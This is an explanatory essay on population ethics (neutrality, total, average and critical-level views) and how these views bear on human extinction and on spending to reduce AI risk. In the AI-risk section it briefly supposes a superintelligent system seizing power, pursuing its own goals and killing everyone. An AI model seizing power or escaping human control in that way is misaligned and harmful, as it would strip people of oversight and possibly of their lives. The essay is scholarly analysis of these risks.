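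McMahan makes a similar argument about settling a distant planet with a huge population, most of them at +10 and far fewer at −10. If happy lives count for nothing, settling the planet would be wrong, and McMahan thinks this is absurd. Roberts answers that settling it is permissible, because each possible settler has a much better chance of a good life than of a bad one, and parents may take such gambles on behalf of a child who already exists. Roberts thus avoids a duty to choose extinction, but still accepts Holtug's ranking, on which the world with the settlers is worse than the world without them. And since some settlers in so large a population are practically certain to be miserable, Roberts's answer permits people to bring about an outcome they know will be worse.

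Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, rejects the ranking itself. Holtug assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. Anyone who accepts neutrality already has reason to deny this, because of an argument that Broome devised as an objection to neutrality:

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | does not exist |
| Two | 5 | 1 |
| Three | 4 | 4 |

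Neutrality implies that outcome Two is not worse than One. Three is better than Two, because it has the same people, perfect equality and a higher total (8 against 6). So Three is not worse than One, since if One were better than Three, it would also be better than Two. Yet moving from One to Three makes the first person worse off, and the only other change is the addition of a neutral life, so adding that life must have cancelled the loss.

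Neutral lives can offset misery in the same way. By neutrality, adding two people at level 1 to a population of one person at level 5 does not make things worse. Changing the newcomers' levels to −1 and 5 is then plausibly an improvement, because one gains 4 and the other loses only 2. The result is therefore not worse than the original population, although it contains an added miserable life. So a future with some miserable people and many happy ones need not be worse than extinction, and Holtug's conclusion does not follow from the asymmetry.

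Broome rejects neutrality because he thinks a neutral thing should not be able to cancel a bad one. Global warming will probably change how many people ever live. If this change is neutral, it could cancel all the harm that warming does, and we would have to conclude that warming is probably not bad.

The same reasoning also undermines the case for survival, as Mogensen (2023) shows with another three outcomes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. In the first, one person lives at welfare level 5. In the second, that person is at 6 and a newcomer is at 1. In the third, both are at 5. By neutrality, the third is not better than the first. But the third is better than the second, since its welfare is equally distributed and its total is 10 rather than 7. So the second cannot be better than the first, although the original person is better off and the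 newcomer has a life worth living. Even if continuing the human race would benefit people who exist anyway, adding neutral lives could cancel that benefit.

Frick has tried to block the cancelling of losses by letting the ranking depend on the available options. On this later view, outcome One in the table above is better than Three when they are the only options. Two is not worse than One when those are the only options, but it becomes worse once Three is available, because leaving the second person at 1 is then unjust. Mogensen replies that the three outcomes might arise naturally, with nobody choosing between them and so nobody acting unjustly. It is hard to see why One should be better than Three when we choose between them but not when they arise naturally.

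### Neutrality, longtermism and the value of humanity

Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Kieran Setiya objected in 2022 that if neutrality is right, the extra lives that longtermists count do not make the world better "all by themselves", and small risks of extinction need not swamp everything else. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, argues that neutrality offers much less protection than this. (Steele returned to the subject in "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).)

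Steele combines neutrality with the total view for populations of the same size. Suppose 100 people live at level 10, and we add 10,000 people at level zero, the bottom of the neutral range. Neutrality implies that the addition does not make things worse. If we then move everyone to level 1, the total rises from 1,000 to 10,100, which is an improvement. The result is therefore not worse than the starting point, even though the original people have lost nine-tenths of their well-being. Enough newcomers can offset a loss of any size in this way. The total view implies that the result is better, and neutrality only weakens that conclusion to "not worse".

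Steele finds the opposite result more disturbing. Any gain to present people, however large, can also fail to make things better if enough new people come with it, even if their lives are excellent. Setiya had compared world peace, the death of 99 percent of the world's population, and extinction. Under neutrality, extinction may well be incomparable with the death of 99 percent, which fits Setiya's position. But it may also be incomparable with world peace, in which everyone alive does far better and their descendants flourish. Someone who turned to neutrality because longtermism seemed to conflict with common sense should be uncomfortable with that. Steele still thinks some version of neutrality may be defensible.

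*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) offers a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on the value of extra lives. Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to help humanity survive. We respond similarly to species and languages. Someone who values a language has reason to keep it alive, but no obvious reason to want as many speakers as possible. Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that we don't respond this way to everything we value. We can value a concert, for example, without wanting it to go on for as long as possible. Frick's argument therefore works only if humanity is more like a language than a concert. It also leaves open how strong the reason is, and a fairly small population might be enough to satisfy it.

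Mogensen also argues that even if humanity's survival makes the future better in one respect, it brings a great many neutral lives, which could cancel that value as easily as they cancel gains in well-being. Frick could reply that the value of humanity gives us a reason to protect it whether or not its survival makes the outcome better overall. This reason to prevent extinction would not come from population axiology.

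## What the views imply for human extinction and risk from AI

Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, counting those alive now, at an average welfare level of 10. If humanity survives, another 900 billion will live, either at level 12 or at level 8. If humanity dies out, it does so painlessly, as with Glover's infertility pill, so the two outcomes differ only in whether the later people exist. The table shows how much survival adds to the value of the outcome, with people counted in billions.

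| View | Future people at 12 | Future people at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +10,800 | +7,200 |
| Average | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Variable value, g(n) = 100n/(n + 100) | +573 | +245 |
| Critical level, α = 10 | +1,800 | −1,800 |
| Only present people count | 0 | 0 |

Each view has its own units, so only the signs are comparable between rows. The +245 is also sensitive to the unit in which we count people. If we count in millions and keep the same g, the first 100 billion people bring g close to its upper limit, and survival at level 8 becomes a loss of about 179.

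The average and critical-level rows have the same signs because the critical level happens to equal the average so far. More generally, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that if enough people exist whatever we choose, the average view ranks our options as a critical-level view does, with the critical level at those people's average. Adding n people at level w to a background of Z people at level c changes the average by n(w − c)/(Z + n). When n is much smaller than Z, this is roughly the critical-level score, n(w − c), divided by the constant Z. Variable value views converge with critical-level views in the same way.

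Counting past people can reverse the average view's priorities. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at level 1. We could either raise them all to level 2 or add any number of new people at level 1.5. If nobody else ever lives, the average view prefers the first option, which brings the average to 2, while the second always leaves it below 1.5. But suppose another 100 billion people lived in the past, also at level 1. Then raising the ten billion to level 2 increases the average by about 0.09, while adding a trillion people at 1.5 increases it by about 0.45.

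The real background population may be much larger than 100 billion, because it includes past animals and perhaps life on other planets. Tarsney and Thomas conclude that avoiding extinction matters much more on the average view than people usually suppose. Their conclusion holds only if future lives are better than the background average, and the gain levels off once the future population is larger than the background population. Anyone persuaded by the Egyptology objection will also dislike an argument that makes the value of our survival depend on how well extinct animals lived.

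### Greaves's argument in 2016

In the Cambridge talk, Greaves contrasted a "dismissive" and a "serious" view of extinction. On the dismissive view, premature extinction is bad only because of the pain and suffering it involves. On the serious view, the loss of future lives is also astronomically bad. Greaves gave the example of losing a million years of human life at today's population and quality of life. That loss would be 100,000 times as large as the gain from making everyone's life a tenth better for a hundred years.

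Greaves traced the dismissive view of extinction risk to person-affecting axiologies and argued that every precise version of them has some absurd implication. She also rejected the average view, called the total view "(arguably) the front-runner", and concluded that extinction risk is very plausibly extremely serious. "Population Axiology", published the next year, does not name a front-runner.

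The talk's argument works by elimination, but its slides consider only those three kinds of view. They omit critical-level and variable value views, which the survey covers at length, and the table shows that a critical-level view can count survival as a loss. So the talk gives a reason to prefer the total view to two of its rivals, but not to the others.

In the second half of the talk, Greaves asked whether someone who accepts the total view should want a smaller population today. More people probably means faster scientific progress, while the pace at which institutions improve may depend more on time than on population size. A larger population might then develop dangerous technologies, such as advanced AI, before it has the means to make them safe. If so, a smaller population now could lead to far more people in the long run. Greaves thought this argument inconclusive.

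### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Greaves and Ord ask what to do if one cannot settle on a view. Someone who acts on the most likely view may choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse, if that view has only a 10% chance of being true. Greaves and Ord favour maximising expected moral value, which averages an option's value over all the views, weighting each by one's credence in it (how likely one thinks it is to be true). A view on which little is at stake then has little influence, even if it is probably right. In the same way, people lock their bicycles although theft is unlikely on any given day, because turning a key takes so little effort.

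One worked example compares the total view with a view that ignores future people. In it, humanity is expected to last another million years, with seven billion people per century, which makes 7 × 10^13 future lives. A policy would cut the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 but reduce the lifetime well-being of everyone alive by 0.1%.

Gain on the total view: 7 × 10^13 × 0.00001 = 7 × 10^8 lives

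Cost on both views: 7 × 10^9 × 0.001 = 7 × 10^6 lives

On the total view, the policy makes things better by the gain minus the loss, which is 99 times the amount by which it makes things worse on the rival view. Adopting the policy therefore has higher expected moral value than not adopting it if one's credence in the total view is more than about 1% of one's credence in the rival view.

Greaves and Ord think that an honest inquirer should probably give the total view at least 1%. Someone who gives it exactly 1% and the rival view 99% breaks even, so on these numbers the most sceptical reader they allow for need not support the policy. But they consider a million years very conservative, and the margin is far larger for settling space. They suppose that 100,000 planets each hold a tenth of Earth's population for 200,000 years, at half our quality of life, and that people now would have to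 give up 10% of their quality of life for a century. The total view then favours settlement by 100 million times as much as the rival view opposes it.

These ratios are meaningful only if the two views share a scale. Suppose someone has equal credence in the total and average views, and must choose between four people at welfare level 50 and sixteen at level 25. The larger population has a total that is 200 higher and an average that is 25 lower, so its expected value is 87.5 higher. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its units, and if we multiply its values by a million, the smaller population has the higher expected value.

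In the extinction example, Greaves and Ord assume that a given benefit to someone already alive has the same value on both views, which is natural when the views differ only over whose well-being counts. Other methods try to give each theory equal influence, for instance by making the gap in value between the best and worst options the same on each. The total view then outweighs its rivals much less easily, and only on some versions of these methods.

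Critical-level views complicate the result, because their stakes also grow without limit as the population grows. Spreading credence over several critical levels has the same effect as putting it all on their credence-weighted average. Someone equally divided between the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and a view with a critical level of 10 should act as if the level were 5, and so should favour human survival if future people would have a welfare level of 8. If nine-tenths of their credence is on the level of 10, the effective level is 9, and survival at a welfare level of 8 counts as worse than extinction.

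Greaves and Ord also leave out views that rank populations incompletely, including some of the main person-affecting views, such as Heyd's and Bader's. Their method leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. Given any credence in the total view or a critical-level view, for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population living just above the effective critical level has a higher expected moral value.

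They concede that this may be a reason to modify the method when credences are tiny and stakes are enormous. They compare it with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises any reward you name, so that even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify handing it over. They think preventing extinction is more like buying home insurance, because 1% is not a tiny credence and most people already think extinction would be very bad. They do not argue against readers who would rather reject the method altogether.

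### The case for reducing risk from AI

Strong longtermism is the thesis that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend it in *The case for strong longtermism* by comparing ways to spend $100. Their near-term benchmark is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. (These figures come from the 2021 working paper; a chapter with the same title is in the 2025 collection edited by Greaves and colleagues.)

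Their main example for the far future is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, the spending lowers the absolute risk by 1 in 100,000, or by 1 in 10^12 for each $100.

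| Expected future lives | Basis | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Main estimate, allowing for space settlement and digital minds | 10^12 |
| 10^18 | Low estimate, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system | 10^6 |
| 10^14 | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 100 |

Of the kinds of new spending they put figures on, only work on AI beats bednets on all three estimates. On the lowest estimate, $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than the same amount spent on bednets, and $100 spent on further asteroid detection saves 0.00003.

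These inputs are dated. The expert surveys behind the risk estimate are from 2008 and 2018, and both had a median of 5%, which Greaves and MacAskill cut to 0.1% to be cautious. The 1% figure is more doubtful because it is their own guess, made when the only major foundation focused on these risks spent under $30 million a year on them. They call this neglect crucial to the argument, since the next billion dollars should achieve less once others have funded the best work. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such causes.

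All of this assumes the total view. Greaves and MacAskill concede that if preventing extinction were the only way to improve the far future, the case might depend on a controversial population axiology. They reply that AI catastrophes need not make the future population smaller. A superintelligent system that seized power might settle other star systems in pursuit of its own goals, and a dictator who used AI to stay in power might want a large and lasting civilisation. Work on AI safety would then improve future lives without changing how many there are.

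Suppose that, in the example from the start of this section, 900 billion people live either way, at level 12 if the transition to superintelligence goes well and at level 2 if it goes badly. The good future is better by 9,000 on the total view and on every critical-level view, by 9 on the average view, and by 818 on the variable value view. The difference is still zero only on the view that ignores future people.

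But somebody must exist to benefit, and after a takeover that kills everyone, the later population might consist entirely of AI systems. If they have no experiences and no well-being, the outcome is extinction on a welfare-based axiology, and the case again depends on the value of extra lives. If they do have well-being, they might be miserable or live better than we would have. Greaves and MacAskill argue that leading theories of consciousness allow for digital minds and that such minds could matter as much as people do, but add that the value of such a future depends on the ruling system's goals. Their scenario of a human dictator with human subjects avoids the problem of there being nobody to benefit, though it is only one part of the risk.

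The reply also fails on several person-affecting views. The people who live under a benign system will be different individuals from those who would have lived under a hostile one, so the two futures are incomparable on Heyd's early view and almost certainly on Bader's. Greaves and MacAskill set these views aside as implausible because they have this result. Meacham's view, which matches people with counterparts, usually gives the answer they want. Their reply therefore makes the argument depend much less on the total view, but it persuades only those who already think that future people's well-being counts whoever they turn out to be.

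### Counting only people now alive

Extinction would also kill everyone alive. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the 2025 collection, Shulman and Thornley argue that this is reason enough for governments to do much more to prevent catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates, they put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85% over ten years, which gives the average American roughly a 1% risk of dying in one.

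They describe precautions costing less than $400 billion and assume that these would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The benefit is $646 billion if each life is valued at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and the total is heavily discounted for the ten-year wait. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

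The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, as Shulman and Thornley admit, and if the true figure is under about 0.08, the benefit to living Americans is less than the cost. An advantage of their argument is that it justifies only a limited sum. The longtermist argument "overshoots", in their word, because it would justify imposing extreme burdens on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. But concern for people now alive gives little support to measures such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

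Counting only existing people can also be a reason to take risks with AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, and so raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone at once, going ahead increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize. If success added only 20 years, it would be 33%. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom's model often recommends some delay, but typically of less than ten years.

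Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective, on which possible future generations count too, for later work. In a 2003 paper, he found that even very long delays can be worthwhile from that perspective if they reduce existential risk. Person-affecting views can justify both Shulman and Thornley's spending on safety and a gamble with everyone's life that the total view would rule out, so they don't simply make AI risk less important.

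### Whether preventing extinction is the best use of money

Parfit thought the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the one that kills 99%. If the survivors repopulate the Earth, the loss is limited to a few generations, whereas extinction prevents all future generations from existing. Someone who accepts the total view can still doubt that preventing extinction should come first.

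Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept the ethics of this argument but question its demographic assumption that the population would at least partly recover. If a nuclear war destroyed half the world's people and half its capital, each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before. Wages therefore wouldn't change, and in standard economic models people would go on having the same number of children. The population would then permanently be half as large as it would have been without the war. In that case, preventing the loss of half the population would be worth half as much as preventing extinction, so it would be equally cost-effective if it cost half as much.

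The 2025 version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, uses the deliberately odd example of saving a life with bednets and giving the region $40,000 of extra capital to match. This costs about $45,000 in total and, on these models, makes every later generation slightly larger. If 10^24 people are still to come, $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10^11 lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, but only about a quarter of their figure for AI. Alexandrie and Eden do not take the number literally, because it requires today's fertility patterns to persist indefinitely.

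In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit population size, the population does recover after a disaster. But permanently expanding those resources also enlarges every later generation, and may be as good a use of money as preventing extinction. The challenge is weaker against the AI scenarios in which the population is large either way, because what is at stake there is how well people live.

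### Citations of the survey

"Greaves (2017)" can refer to "Population Axiology" or to a survey of arguments about discounting the future, so readers who trace these arguments back to it should check which is meant. In one place, Greaves and MacAskill's paper uses it for the discounting survey. Thornley's summary of that paper cites the fifth section of "Population Axiology" on person-affecting views and extinction, although "Population Axiology" itself covers only the views, not extinction.

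The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also cites the survey in work on whether people can control advanced AI. The survey can support the claim that plausible moral principles conflict, which matters to anyone hoping to give an AI system a consistent set of values, but it contains no evidence about whether such a system would stay under human control.
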